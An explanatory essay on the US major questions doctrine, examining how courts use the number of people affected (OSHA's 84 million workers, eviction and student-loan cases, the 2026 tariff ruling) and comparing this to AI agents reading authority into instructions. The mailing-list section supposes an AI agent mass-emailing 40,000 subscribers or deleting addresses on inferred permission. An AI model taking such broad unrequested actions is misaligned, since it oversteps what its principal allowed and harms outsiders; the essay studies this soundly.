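# Number of People Affected and Effects on Outsiders as Signs That an Agent Has Exceeded Its Authority

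## The major questions doctrine and inferred authority

American courts use the major questions doctrine to decide whether a government agency has claimed more power than Congress gave it. An agency, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), has only the powers that Congress grants it by statute. Under the doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it takes an action of vast economic and political significance, and a vague statute that could be stretched to cover the action is not enough. The Supreme Court had reasoned this way for decades before a majority opinion first used the doctrine's name in 2022. Judges recognize actions of this significance partly by the number of people they affect.

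The same problem arises outside administrative law. Anyone who acts on another's instructions has to work out what those instructions permit, because no instruction lists everything. That now includes AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks for a user by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages or spending money. If an AI agent is about to do something that would affect a great many people, or people who had no part in instructing it, that may be evidence that it has read too much into its instructions.

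### Delegation in general words

*The Supreme Court’s “Major Questions” Doctrine* (2022), a briefing from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, starts from the fact that Congress often sets a broad goal and leaves an agency to write the detailed rules. Congress charged the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) with ensuring "safe and healthful working conditions." It let the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) issue regulations that the director judges necessary to prevent the spread of communicable diseases. It told the EPA to set pollution limits for power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction." Agencies have relied on these phrases for a vaccine mandate, a ban on evictions and a national shift away from coal, though none of the phrases mentions those measures.

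Congress usually delegates broadly on purpose. Lazarus (2024), writing about environmental law, argues that Congress chose to delegate to expert agencies because it knew it could not anticipate changes in science, the economy and technology and respond to them in time. A statute that named every permitted measure would be out of date within a few years. Broad wording avoids this problem but leaves lasting uncertainty about where the agency's power ends, which a judge has to resolve when someone harmed by a rule sues.

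Judges ordinarily interpret a grant of authority by reading the disputed words in context, including the surrounding provisions and similar laws, and by applying common sense about what powers Congress tends to delegate. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court of the United States held that an emergency-powers statute did not let the president impose tariffs. The government had relied on a power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. Justice Elena Kagan pointed out that the same provision has nine verbs and eleven objects, which combine into 99 permitted actions, and that none of the other 98 raises revenue. Congress also usually uses words like "duty" and "surcharge" when it authorizes tariffs, and it used none of them here. Kagan concluded that this ordinary reading settled the question without the major questions doctrine.

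Under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so ambiguity favored the agency. The Supreme Court abandoned that approach in 2024. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, so older descriptions of the major questions doctrine as an exception to *Chevron* are out of date.

### What a demand for clear authorization changes

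According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Major Questions Doctrine* (2022), the Supreme Court has rejected agencies' claims of authority over issues of "vast 'economic and political significance'" when Congress has not clearly given the agency that authority. The quoted phrase comes from earlier decisions. The Court has never set a dollar amount or a number of people affected above which a question becomes major.

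Once a judge decides that a question is major, the agency has to show more than it otherwise would. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022; reprinted in FindLaw, 2024), the EPA had based its limits for power plants partly on shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables, which it argued was a "system of emission reduction." The majority accepted that the phrase could be defined that way but still ruled against the agency, calling for "something more than a merely plausible textual basis" (excerpted in Barnett and Blackman, *Constitutional Law*, 2022). Ronald Levin, a professor of administrative law, describes the requirement in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* as "stronger statutory support than a court would ordinarily require."

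The justices disagree about how clearly Congress must authorize the power an agency claims. Justice Neil Gorsuch treats the doctrine as a clear-statement rule. The Congressional Research Service (2023) explains that such rules are presumptions that favor or disfavor certain outcomes and so build a value choice into the reading of a statute. On his view, an agency with a good textual argument can still lose because Congress did not grant the power expressly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett treats the size of the claimed power as part of the context that any sensible reader would use to find the text's most natural meaning. She wrote in *Learning Resources* that clues less obvious than an express grant can be enough. If the text, read in context, favors the agency but does not expressly grant the power, Barrett would let the agency act, while Gorsuch might not.

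Tariff law offers an example of clear authorization. In one trade statute, Congress explicitly allowed the president to impose a "temporary import surcharge" in the form of duties, capped at 15 percent and 150 days. Few cases are this clear, and Gorsuch, concurring in *West Virginia*, listed the indirect clues that judges use instead: where the provision sits in the wider statute, how old it is and what problem it addressed, how the agency has read it in the past, and whether the action matches the agency's mission and expertise.

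The doctrine sends the agency back to Congress rather than permanently barring any action. In practice, as Lazarus complains, this means that Congress must pass a second law to confirm what it may have thought it had already allowed, and a divided Congress may never do so, in which case the demand for clarity works as a refusal. Congress can try to draft more specifically, but the Congressional Research Service noted that the Court had left open how, or even whether, Congress can authorize an agency to deal with major problems that nobody has yet foreseen. Leske (2026) goes further and argues that the doctrine moves legislative power to judges, since they decide both what is major and what is clear. Defenders reply that the alternative lets the agency decide the extent of its own power. Both sides are arguing about who should bear the consequences of an unclear instruction, a question that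 is not specific to American government.

### The signs of a major question

Judges have named several signs that an agency's action is major enough to require clear authorization. One is the number of people affected. The Court observed, for example, that OSHA's vaccination and testing rule would reach about 84 million workers. Judges have also considered money, including compliance costs and the share of the economy that an agency proposes to regulate. Political controversy matters too, especially if Congress has considered and rejected a similar measure. Judges are suspicious when an agency discovers an "unheralded" power in an old statute, and they expect it to explain why nobody noticed the power before. They are also suspicious when an agency acts far from its expertise, as when a public health agency regulates housing, and they hesitate when it enters a field that state law normally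 governs, such as landlord-tenant relations. The number of people affected is the subject here, and the other signs matter mainly where they change what that number can show.

The number of people affected is one piece of evidence that a judge weighs with others, not a test in its own right. Gorsuch's list of triggers in *West Virginia* covers political significance, economic weight and intrusion on state law, but does not separately list how many people an action affects. Max Sarinsky, a lawyer at New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, concludes in Notice & Comment's *Tallying the Votes from Learning Resources* that most of the current justices would not apply the doctrine on significance alone. The claimed power must also be new and transform the agency's role.

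### From Congress to the user of an AI agent

In law, a principal gives instructions and an agent acts on them. In *Learning Resources*, Gorsuch described Congress as the principal and executive officials as its agents, and he used old private disputes to show how courts have treated agents who claim unusual powers. In an 1841 English case, the manager of a mine had borrowed money on the owners' credit to keep it running. The court held that the power to manage the mine did not include borrowing, even in an emergency, because borrowing was not a usual part of running a mine and nobody had expressly allowed it.

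In Barrett's own example, a parent hands a babysitter a credit card with the instruction to make sure the kids have fun, and the babysitter takes them to an amusement park for two days, with a night in a hotel. The trip is fun, so it fits the literal instruction. Barrett and Gorsuch agree that the babysitter has probably gone too far, though they disagree about whether common sense or a special norm about delegated power explains why. The example also shows that an agent can exceed its authority even when only a few children are involved.

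Researchers have already extended this kind of reasoning from babysitters to software. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe that law and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and as they should) share problems of authority and delegation. They suggest that methods of legal interpretation could guide AI systems where rules or specifications are incomplete. Their paper surveys a young field and sets out a research program, so it supports exploring the parallel but doesn't show that any particular doctrine will carry over to AI.

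Suppose the owner of a small shop tells an AI agent to "clean up the mailing list" of 40,000 addresses. The instruction surely covers merging duplicate entries, and it probably covers deleting addresses that have rejected every message for a year. But the agent might also remove everyone who has not opened a message in six months, or write to all 40,000 subscribers to ask them to confirm that they want to stay. People describe both actions as cleaning up a list, just as one can describe a move away from coal as a system for reducing emissions. Any permission the agent finds for either action is inferred authority, meaning permission it reads into an instruction that does not state it.

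If breadth is a clue to meaning, as Barrett argues, the agent should weigh the prospect of sending 40,000 emails along with the other evidence of what the owner likely meant. A rule modeled on Gorsuch's view would instead require express permission for anything extraordinary, even if the wording of the instruction fits it well.

The shop owner is the principal here and the software is the agent. The subscribers are outsiders because the action affects them, but they are neither the agent nor its principals. AI developers more often call outsiders "third parties" or "non-principals." How many people an action affects is a separate question from whether they are outsiders. An email to the whole list affects many people, all of them outsiders. Forwarding one subscriber's private complaint to her employer mainly affects a single person, but she is an outsider and had no say in it. If 300 employees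 each instruct the same scheduling agent to manage their calendars, a change to how it books meetings among them affects 300 people but no outsiders.

Courts rarely separate these questions in cases about agencies. Almost everyone affected by a federal rule is outside both Congress and the agency, so a judge can infer very little from the presence of outsiders about whether the agency has overstepped. (Voters do choose Congress, which gives them a link to the principal that the shop's subscribers lack.) Many of an AI agent's tasks, however, affect only the user, so an effect on an outsider may be informative in a way it could not be for OSHA.

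One weakness in the parallel is that Congress has 535 members and answers slowly. A new statute has to pass both chambers and then win the president's signature or survive a veto, and Gorsuch regards that difficulty as deliberate. An agency that is unsure what Congress meant in 1970 has no single person to ask, so it must infer the meaning from the text, and a court may later read the text differently. Mistakes are also hard to reverse. Gorsuch notes in *Learning Resources* that a private principal can withdraw an agent's authority for the future, whereas Congress may have to overcome the veto of the president who holds the power it wants back.

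A false alarm does less harm here than in court, because the shop owner can often answer in seconds. When judges find that a question is major, they may stop a program for years, and they reserve the finding for extraordinary cases. An AI agent with the same suspicion may only need to ask one short question, so a number of people far below 84 million could be reason enough to ask. Usually no judge is involved, so the agent has to assess its own authority before it acts. Asking is sometimes inconvenient, since the owner may be asleep or may have handed over the task to avoid questions. Still, if the agent emails 40,000 people without asking, an owner who finds out the next morning can withdraw its permission but cannot recall the message.

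## How the Supreme Court has used the number of people affected

The Supreme Court has never explained how much the number of people affected should matter, so the evidence is how the justices have used that number in particular cases. The clearest statement that it matters at all is in a lower-court judge's dissent about internet regulation.

### A factor on a list

In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission adopted a net neutrality rule that classed internet service providers as common carriers, companies that generally have to carry all traffic on equal terms. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule, and in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2017) the full court declined to rehear the case. Judge Brett Kavanaugh dissented. He conceded that the Supreme Court had given no "bright-line test" for telling major rules from ordinary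 ones, but he thought its decisions pointed to several relevant factors, including the money at stake for the parties, the overall effect on the economy, "the number of people affected," and the attention that Congress and the public had paid to the issue.

Kavanaugh presented this list as a summary of earlier decisions, but the four he cited give little support for treating the number of people affected as a separate factor. One concerned tobacco, an industry that the Food and Drug Administration had not previously regulated. Another concerned rate-filing requirements that were "utterly central" to a telephone statute, and a third involved assisted suicide, a matter of intense public debate. Only the fourth, *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), included a large count, which was of greenhouse gas emitters.

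When Kavanaugh applied the list, he wrote that the rule would affect every internet service provider, every content provider and every consumer. He did not estimate how many that was, and a precise count would have added little. He then discussed the financial impact, years of failed bills in Congress and the roughly 4 million public comments the FCC had received. He also admitted that recognizing a major rule sometimes has a "know it when you see it" quality, which is hard to reconcile with treating any one factor as a measurement.

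Judge Sri Srinivasan, who had voted to uphold the rule, was willing to assume that it was major. He thought the FCC still won, because the Supreme Court had recognized in *Brand X* (2005) that the communications statute let the FCC choose how to classify broadband service. Kavanaugh objected that the Court had called the statute ambiguous in that case, and that an ambiguous statute cannot be clear authorization. Srinivasan replied that a statute can be unclear about how to classify a service and still be clear about who gets to decide. The number of internet users could help show that the FCC needed clear authorization, but not whether Congress had given it.

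### A second ground in the eviction case

Kavanaugh had joined the Supreme Court by the time it considered the CDC's ban on evictions. Congress had passed a 120-day moratorium in March 2020, limited to properties with federal assistance or federally backed loans. When that expired, the CDC imposed one that covered all residential properties nationwide. The version at issue in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021) applied in counties with substantial or high COVID-19 transmission and protected tenants who declared financial need.

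The majority's unsigned opinion started with the text of the 1944 provision that lets the CDC issue regulations against the interstate spread of disease. Read alone, this general power might cover almost anything, but the majority interpreted it in light of the measures the provision goes on to list, such as fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of contaminated articles. Those measures all deal with the disease itself. An eviction ban is much less direct, since it prevents interstate infection only if some evicted tenants would have moved to another state and some of those would have been infected. The majority thought it "a stretch" to find such a ban in the provision.

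The majority turned to size only after that. It wrote that "even if the text were ambiguous," the "sheer scope" of the authority the CDC claimed would count against the CDC's reading. Citing the government's own filing, it noted that at least 80 percent of the country fell within the moratorium, including between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction. The 80 percent figure describes where the order applied, not the share of people it kept in their homes. The majority also cited the nearly $50 billion that Congress had provided in emergency rental assistance as a proxy for the economic impact, and it objected that the CDC had entered a field that belongs mainly to the states.

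The majority also considered what else the CDC could do if it could order anything it considered necessary. It asked whether the agency could require free grocery delivery to the homes of the sick, or free high-speed internet for people working remotely. The government had identified no limit that would rule these out. No earlier regulation under the provision had come close to the moratorium in size, and violators faced fines of up to $250,000 and a year in jail. The hypothetical orders bear more directly than the number of tenants on whether Congress could have intended the CDC's reading, because they show what that reading would permit beyond a single order.

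Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting with two colleagues, noted that fewer than 20 percent of counties would have met the order's criteria in late June 2021, but more than 90 percent did by late August. The Delta variant had spread in the meantime, but the CDC needed the same reading of the 1944 provision in both months. The majority's textual objection would have applied equally to a moratorium covering a fifth of the counties, although its argument from scope would have looked weaker.

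Breyer also disputed that the power was out of proportion to the statute. Everyone agreed that the CDC could impose quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. And in late 2020 Congress had extended the CDC's moratorium by a month, in a law that referred to the provision the CDC was using. On this view, the moratorium covered many tenants because the emergency was large, and Congress had empowered the CDC to deal with such emergencies.

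The case reached the justices as an emergency application. A trial court had ruled the moratorium unlawful but suspended its own ruling during the appeal, and the Supreme Court lifted the suspension. Formally, the majority was predicting who would win, and it found it "difficult to imagine" the landlords losing. As the words "even if" show, it gave the number of tenants as further support for a conclusion it had already reached from the text.

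### The number comes first in the vaccination case

The number of people affected was more prominent in *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, decided on January 13, 2022. OSHA had issued an emergency rule requiring employers with 100 or more employees to ensure that their workers were vaccinated or tested weekly. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the Court put the number of workers affected at over 84 million. The Court said this was no "everyday exercise of federal power." According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *The OSHA Mandate Decision and the Sixth Circuit*, the phrase came from Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton's dissent in the court below, and the justices went directly from it to the major questions doctrine.

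In the OSHA case, the number of people affected helped set the standard that the statute's text had to meet, whereas in the eviction case the Court turned to the number only after finding that the text did not support the agency. The *Supreme Court Report* of the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) quotes the Court's description of the OSHA rule as a significant encroachment into the lives and health of "a vast number of employees." Because this made the rule an exercise of power of vast economic and political significance, the Court asked whether the statute "plainly" authorized the mandate. It held that the statute did not, because Congress had empowered OSHA to set workplace safety standards and not "broad public health measures."

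The Court described the rule in terms of both how many employees it affected and how deeply it intruded on them. A rule telling the same 84 million people to read a safety notice would hardly have prompted the same words. The rule was also unusual because OSHA had never imposed such a mandate before. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog identifies this novelty, together with the lack of clear authorization, as the Court's chief complaint. In contrasting the rule with everyday power, the Court was comparing it with what OSHA normally does.

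The Court also treated the number of people affected as evidence about what kind of problem OSHA was regulating, which is more informative than size alone. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2022) reports that the Court would not let OSHA regulate the "hazards of daily life" merely on the ground that most Americans have jobs and face the same risks at work. If OSHA could act against any danger that workers meet during the day, its power over workplaces would become a power over nearly every risk in ordinary life. Almost everyone faced the virus, at work and elsewhere, and this was a reason to doubt that it was an occupational hazard in the statute's sense.

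The Court accepted that OSHA could still issue targeted rules for jobs with features that made the virus especially dangerous. Its examples were researchers who handle the virus and people who work in unusually crowded or cramped places. Such rules would be lawful because they address a danger specific to the job, not because they cover fewer people. A vaccination rule for ten thousand office workers chosen at random would affect far fewer people than the actual mandate, but it would still have no connection to any danger specific to their jobs. In accepting targeted rules, the Court also set no maximum size for a group of workers who share an occupational risk.

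Like the eviction decision, this was a ruling on a request for emergency relief. The Court suspended the rule because the challengers were likely to win. Three justices dissented. On the same day, the Court let a separate vaccination rule for health-care workers take effect.

### Emitters, insurance customers and borrowers

Cases from before the pandemic show that a large count does not always refer to people and does not always hurt the government. In *Utility Air*, the EPA had read the Clean Air Act to extend two permit programs to many small sources of greenhouse gases. In the D.C. Circuit case, Kavanaugh summarized the reading as covering millions of previously unregulated emitters. The Supreme Court rejected the reading, and its opinion is the source of much of the language that judges now use about agencies that discover an "unheralded power" in an old statute. But the Court was counting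 permits and emitters. A school or an apartment building can be one emitter however many people study or live there, so the figure reflects growth in the EPA's workload and the burden of compliance, not the number of people affected.

In *King v. Burwell* (2015), the Court did refer to the number of people affected, and the government won. The Affordable Care Act offered tax credits to help people buy health insurance through online marketplaces called exchanges. The dispute was whether the credits were available on exchanges that the federal government had set up. In a passage reproduced in Law & Liberty's *There and Back Again (King v. Burwell, Part Two)*, the Court reasoned that the credits involved billions of dollars a year and affected the price of health insurance "for millions of people," which made their availability a question of deep economic and political significance. The Court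 doubted that Congress had left such a question to an agency, so it interpreted the statute itself instead of deferring to the Internal Revenue Service. It reached the same answer as the agency and upheld the credits by six votes to three, as SCOTUSblog's *King v. Burwell* records.

In *King*, the millions of people affected were a reason for judges to decide the question themselves under *Chevron*, which was still in force, but not a reason to presume that the agency was wrong. That changed with the pandemic cases. *NFIB v. OSHA*, an article in the South Carolina Law Review, suggests that by 2022 the doctrine might have become a separate rule of interpretation instead of an exception to *Chevron*. Because of the number of people affected, an agency could now lose its power to act, not just the court's deference to its interpretation.

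In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the people affected stood to gain from the action. The secretary of education had planned to cancel about $430 billion in student loans, relying on the HEROES Act, a 2003 statute that let him "waive or modify" student aid rules in a national emergency. Six justices ruled against the plan. Shugerman (2023) notes that Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion was only the second majority opinion to use the term "major questions doctrine".

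Roberts again dealt with the text first. He reasoned that to "modify" a provision is to change it modestly, and that the secretary had in effect written a new loan-forgiveness program. He turned to the numbers later, in answering the government's argument that Congress had wanted the secretary to have wide discretion in emergencies. Roberts pointed out that the secretary claimed the power to release 43 million borrowers from their obligations. He could not believe that the Congress that passed the act, if asked, would have said the secretary could use it to cancel the entire balances of 20 million borrowers "as a pandemic winds down to its end."

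This hypothetical question is one of the better uses of a number in these cases, because it connects the number to what the legislature might have expected. But its force does not come only from the 20 million, since Roberts also included the $430 billion and the fading emergency. He stressed, too, that Congress had passed the act unanimously, whereas it had considered more than 80 student loan bills in a later session and the public was sharply divided. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, had asked instead whether the secretary could give borrowers more relief when an emergency had done them greater harm, and she thought Congress would have said yes. Both questions concern the same plan and the same borrowers, so the number did not settle which better captured what Congress had in mind.

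The government also argued that the doctrine should apply only when an agency regulates people, not when it gives them benefits. Kavanaugh had drawn a similar distinction in a footnote to his 2017 dissent, describing *King* as somewhat different from the usual cases because it concerned subsidies. The majority in *Nebraska* rejected the distinction and cited *King*, which involved millions of insurance customers, as an example of a major question about benefits. People whom an action helps therefore count, along with those it burdens, in deciding whether a question is major.

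Kagan accused the majority of turning to the doctrine because ordinary interpretation could not support its result. Roberts answered in a footnote that "the statutory text alone precludes the Secretary's program" and that the doctrine was an additional ground. If so, the plan would have failed even if it had covered only a small fraction of the 43 million.

### Stakes measured in dollars

Roberts compared the loan plan with the eviction moratorium by cost rather than by the number of people affected, which was 43 million borrowers for the plan and 6 to 17 million tenants for the moratorium. An outside estimate had put the plan's cost at between $469 billion and $519 billion, which he described as ten times the economic impact that the Court had found significant in the moratorium case.

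Roberts made the same choice in *Learning Resources*, the tariff case the Supreme Court decided on February 20, 2026. The president had imposed duties of at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners, along with separate duties on most goods from Canada, Mexico and China. Tariffs that broad plausibly affect almost everyone who buys things in the United States, but Roberts doesn't estimate how many people that is in the section of his opinion on major questions. He mentions a number of people there only when he reviews past cases and notes that the Court had refused to let OSHA impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million Americans.

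Roberts measured the stakes of the tariffs in money, using the government's own claims. The government had cited projections that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion, and it had said that related international agreements could be worth $15 trillion. He wrote that these stakes "dwarf those of other major questions cases," and he listed $430 billion for the student loans, nearly $50 billion for the eviction moratorium and billions of dollars in compliance costs for the power plant rule in *West Virginia*. He left the borrowers and tenants out of this comparison, and he did not list the OSHA case, in which the number of people had been most prominent.

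Tenants, workers, borrowers and shoppers are affected in such different ways that ranking the cases by headcount would mean little. Dollars at least provide a common unit, though the ranking is still rough. The eviction figure is an appropriation that the Court used as a stand-in for the cost, the loan figure is the debt to be canceled, and the tariff figures are projections by a government that wanted them to look large. But Roberts needed only to show that the tariffs were bigger than anything the Court had called major before, and by his measure they were many times bigger.

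Size was only part of Roberts's argument. He also emphasized that taxation is a core power of Congress and that other statutes authorize tariffs explicitly, with limits. No president had used this statute to impose a tariff in the half century since it was enacted. Roberts was concerned mainly with the breadth of the claimed power, which would have covered any product from any country, at any rate and for any length of time. Even a tariff on one obscure product would have depended on that claim.

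Six justices agreed that the statute did not authorize the tariffs and joined the part of the opinion that based this result on the statute's text. Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined Roberts's section on the major questions doctrine. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined Kagan's opinion, which did not use the doctrine. Kavanaugh dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, and Thomas also wrote separately. Roberts's reply to the main dissent shows that Kavanaugh, who had included the number of people affected in his 2017 list, would have made an exception to the doctrine for foreign affairs.

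A section that only three of nine justices support is not a ruling of the Court, so lower courts do not have to follow it. They must follow the holding on tariffs, which rests on the text. The doctrine survives because majorities adopted it in *West Virginia* and *Nebraska*, and the three dissenters in the tariff case had joined both majorities. *Nebraska* had also applied it to an emergency statute. The Court has not settled whether the doctrine applies with full force in foreign affairs. Three justices rejected an exception for tariffs, three favored one, and three did not need to decide. The ranking in dollars is not binding either. A lower court may still treat the number of people as relevant under the earlier decisions, but *Learning Resources* gives it no new reason to do so.

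### Whether the number has ever decided a case

The number of people affected did not decide any of these cases by itself, and the doctrine makes it unlikely to do so. A large number can help persuade a judge that an agency needs clear authorization, but the judge must still read the statute to determine whether it provides that authorization.

Of the three cases, the OSHA case comes closest to depending on the number of people affected. In the eviction and student loan cases, the majority concluded that the statute's text was enough to defeat the government. In the OSHA case, even if the mandate had covered far fewer than 84 million workers, the Court could have objected that the virus was not an occupational hazard. But it would have needed another reason to require that the statute plainly authorize the mandate, perhaps the mandate's novelty or how far it intruded on each worker. The number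 probably made that requirement easier to justify, but the opinion does not show whether it changed any justice's vote.

A question does not have to affect many people to be major, either. Kavanaugh's examples of major questions include *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), in which the attorney general had tried to stop doctors from prescribing controlled drugs for assisted suicide. Oregon was then the only state that allowed the practice, and few patients there used it. The Court ruled against him because the statute gave him only limited powers over doctors' registrations, and he had used it to claim a "broad and unusual authority" over medical practice on an issue that people across the country were debating.

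## What it means to be affected, and how to count

The numbers of people in these cases measure different things. The 84 million workers in the OSHA case are the people a rule applied to, whereas the 20 million borrowers in the student loan case are people whose debts would have disappeared. In *Economic Significance in the Major Questions Doctrine* (2024), Sarah Oh Lam, an economist and lawyer at the Technology Policy Institute, collects the figures from 19 court decisions in a table. Its column for the number of people includes 10 million health-care workers, 400,000 deaths a year, "50 states" and, in one row, decade-long delays in issuing permits. The judges had evidently not settled on a single quantity to count.

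### Four counts

The people an order affects can be counted in four ways. The first count, the order's coverage, is everyone it applies to, whether or not it changes anything for them. The second is the people it binds by requiring or forbidding them to do something, who may be a much smaller group or a different one. The third is the people whose situation differs from what it would have been without the order. The fourth is the people it affects only indirectly, through prices, taxes or the conduct of others.

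Suppose a city requires landlords to install smoke alarms in rented homes. The rule covers every tenant, but it binds only landlords, and it changes nothing in homes that already have an alarm. It doesn't cover a homeowner next door, but it makes them slightly safer because a fire in the rented home is less likely to spread.

Coverage is usually the easiest of these numbers to find, because it follows from the wording of the order and some basic statistics. Counting the people whose situation changes requires an estimate of what they would have done without the order. Judges and journalists tend to quote coverage, and readers may mistake it for the number of people who would notice a difference.

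### The 84 million workers

OSHA's *COVID-19 Vaccination and Testing; Emergency Temporary Standard* (2021) imposed its duties on covered employers, which could either require vaccination or let workers choose regular testing and a face covering instead. In the economic analysis published with the rule in the Federal Register (2021), OSHA estimated that about 264,000 employers would incur costs. That figure counts organizations, including businesses, nonprofits and local governments, rather than people. The rule would have affected workers through their employers' policies. OSHA nevertheless described the cost of masks and tests as not mandatory for employees, reasoning that anyone unwilling to pay could get vaccinated or leave the job.

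The analysis also shows what OSHA expected to happen to the workers. The figures are rounded, so they don't add up exactly.

| Group of workers | Millions | Share of covered workers |
|---|---|---|
| Employed by covered employers | 102.7 | |
| Covered by the rule | 84.2 | 100% |
| Already vaccinated | 52.5 | 62% |
| Not yet vaccinated | 31.7 | 38% |
| Expected to get vaccinated under employers' policies | 22.7 | 27% |
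| Expected to undergo testing | 6.3 | 7% |
| Expected to return to working from home | 2.6 | 3% |

The first step down, from 102.7 million to 84.2 million, removes people who worked entirely from home or exclusively outdoors. The next step, to 31.7 million, is much larger because more than three in five covered workers were already vaccinated, and the rule required little more of them. OSHA expected most of the remaining workers to get vaccinated. The group it expected to undergo testing was about a thirteenth of the number the Court quoted.

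Even the 22.7 million includes people who would have been vaccinated without the rule. OSHA estimated that 25 percent of covered firms already had a vaccine mandate and assumed that the rule would raise this to 60 percent. If workers were spread evenly between firms with and without mandates, as OSHA also assumed, nearly 8 million of the unvaccinated workers were already under their employer's mandate. Allowing for religious and medical exemptions, perhaps 7 million would have complied anyway, which leaves about 16 million vaccinations caused by the rule. This estimate is rough and relies on OSHA's uncertain assumptions. The surveys behind the 25 percent figure ranged from about 13 to 45 percent.

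Adding the workers who would have been tested or gone back to working from home gives about 25 million people whose situation the rule would have changed. That may still be too many, since OSHA warned that it had probably overcounted affected employees, partly because it included workplaces covered by separate guidance for federal contractors. It also did not account for the vaccination rule for health-care facilities, which the government issued at the same time and which would have led some of the same people to get vaccinated.

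The Court could fairly use 84 million to measure the authority OSHA claimed, because a worker who had chosen to get vaccinated in the spring would still have come under a federal standard in the winter. But the Court also described the rule as an encroachment on the lives and health of a vast number of employees, and 25 million is the better measure of that. It is still a vast number, so the correction would probably not have changed the Court's description.

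### Tenants, landlords and counties

The eviction order is harder to break down, because no one published a comparable analysis. The CDC's *Temporary Halt in Residential Evictions in Communities With Substantial or High Transmission* (2021) bound landlords and anyone else with a legal right to evict, including companies. It protected only tenants who signed a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that among other things they met an income test, could not pay the full rent because of lost income or extraordinary medical bills, were paying as much as they could, and had no other housing available. The CDC estimated that the country had roughly 43 million renters, and most of them could not truthfully have signed.

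The Supreme Court cited the government's own brief, Fletcher's *Response in Opposition* (2021), for both its figures, 80 percent of the country and 6 to 17 million tenants. The brief's 80 percent is a share of counties, which vary enormously in population. RegReport's *New eviction moratorium covers 90% of population, effective to Oct. 3* (2021), a trade newsletter article, gave the share of people as 90 percent. Lam reads the Court's 80 percent as a share of the population and arrives at nearly 240 million people. Whichever share is right, it includes homeowners and others no landlord could have evicted.

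The range of 6 to 17 million seems to combine two competing estimates. The landlords relied on a November 2020 projection that 12.6 to 17.3 million rental households would use the moratorium. Fletcher, the acting solicitor general, called that projection overstated and pointed to a later survey in which about 6.4 million renter households reported being behind on rent. Both estimates count households, but the Court described them as tenants. Many households contain several people, so the number of individuals would be higher.

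Being behind on rent is also different from facing eviction. According to the CDC, just under half of the households behind on rent thought they were likely to be evicted soon, which would be about 3 million households. In 2016, landlords filed 3.6 million eviction cases and won 1.5 million judgments. The CDC expected an unprecedented wave of evictions if protections ended, so past figures may be a poor guide. Still, the figures suggest the order would have kept a few million households in their homes at most, well below the top of the Court's range.

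The order bound the landlords, but the Court gave no number for them in its discussion of scope. It mentioned "millions of landlords" at risk of losing rent only later, when it weighed the harm to each side. Many of them would have lost nothing because their tenants were paying, but a landlord with one rented apartment and a tenant a year behind could have suffered a serious loss.

The CDC's justification depended on indirect effects. It cited a model in which evictions raised the risk of infection by 4 to 40 percent even for people who did not share housing with anyone evicted. By that evidence, the order would have helped much of the public, including people who were neither tenants nor landlords. The Court did not mention this benefit when it described the order's scope.

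The order's coverage also changed from week to week. It applied in a county only while infections there were at a substantial or high level, and it would lapse after 14 consecutive days below that level. By the figures in Justice Breyer's dissent, the number of counties meeting its criteria more than quadrupled between late June and late August 2021, though its wording stayed the same.

Fletcher told the Court that citing the 80 percent figure against the order was "the wrong way to look at it," since the figure showed only how widespread the threat had become. This is a fair point about any order with a built-in condition. Coverage on a single day depends on both the order and that day's circumstances, so a range is more informative. Under the eviction order's criteria, coverage over those two months would range from under a fifth of counties to more than nine-tenths. The landlords could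 reply that the CDC had claimed the power to cover every county if infections rose far enough, and that this maximum is what matters in deciding whether Congress granted that power.

### Number, share and depth

A count can also mislead without a population to compare it with. Lam includes an 1897 case about railway rates that affected "millions of passengers," and she notes that this was then a large share of the American population. The same number would be a small share today. If breadth matters because it shows that an action reaches most of society, the share is the better measure. The absolute number is more useful for estimating the total harm if the action is a mistake.

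A share depends on the group chosen for comparison. The 84.2 million workers were about a quarter of all Americans. In *Response in Opposition to the Applications for a Stay*, Solicitor General Prelogar quoted OSHA's description of the rule as reaching two-thirds of private-sector workers. Prelogar also stressed that Congress had written the statute to protect "every working man and woman in the Nation." Two-thirds is not obviously excessive compared with that group.

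In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the telephone case that Kavanaugh later cited, the Supreme Court used a percentage of customers to interpret the word "special." The FCC could alter certain requirements in special circumstances, and it had relied on this power to excuse most long-distance carriers from filing their rates. In a passage that Lam quotes, the Court found it hard to see how a condition shared by 40 percent of long-distance customers could be "special." The number of customers alone would not have supported that argument, because even a very large number can be a small minority.

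Neither the number nor the share of people affected measures depth, meaning how much the action changes things for each person. The student loan plan would have affected 43 million borrowers, about 20 million of whom would have owed nothing afterward. The other 23 million would have kept making payments, though Lam reports that their median debt would have fallen from $29,400 to $13,600.

The depth of the effect varied even more under the OSHA rule. It would have changed almost nothing for many vaccinated workers, while others would have had to take regular tests or accept an injection they did not want. Those who lost their jobs would have been affected most, and their number was especially hard to predict. In polls from June 2021, about half of unvaccinated workers said they would quit if their employer required the vaccine. OSHA's analysis in the Federal Register found that far fewer actually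 quit. At Houston Methodist, a hospital with 25,000 workers, 3,580 were unvaccinated when it introduced a mandate, and 153 resigned or lost their jobs.

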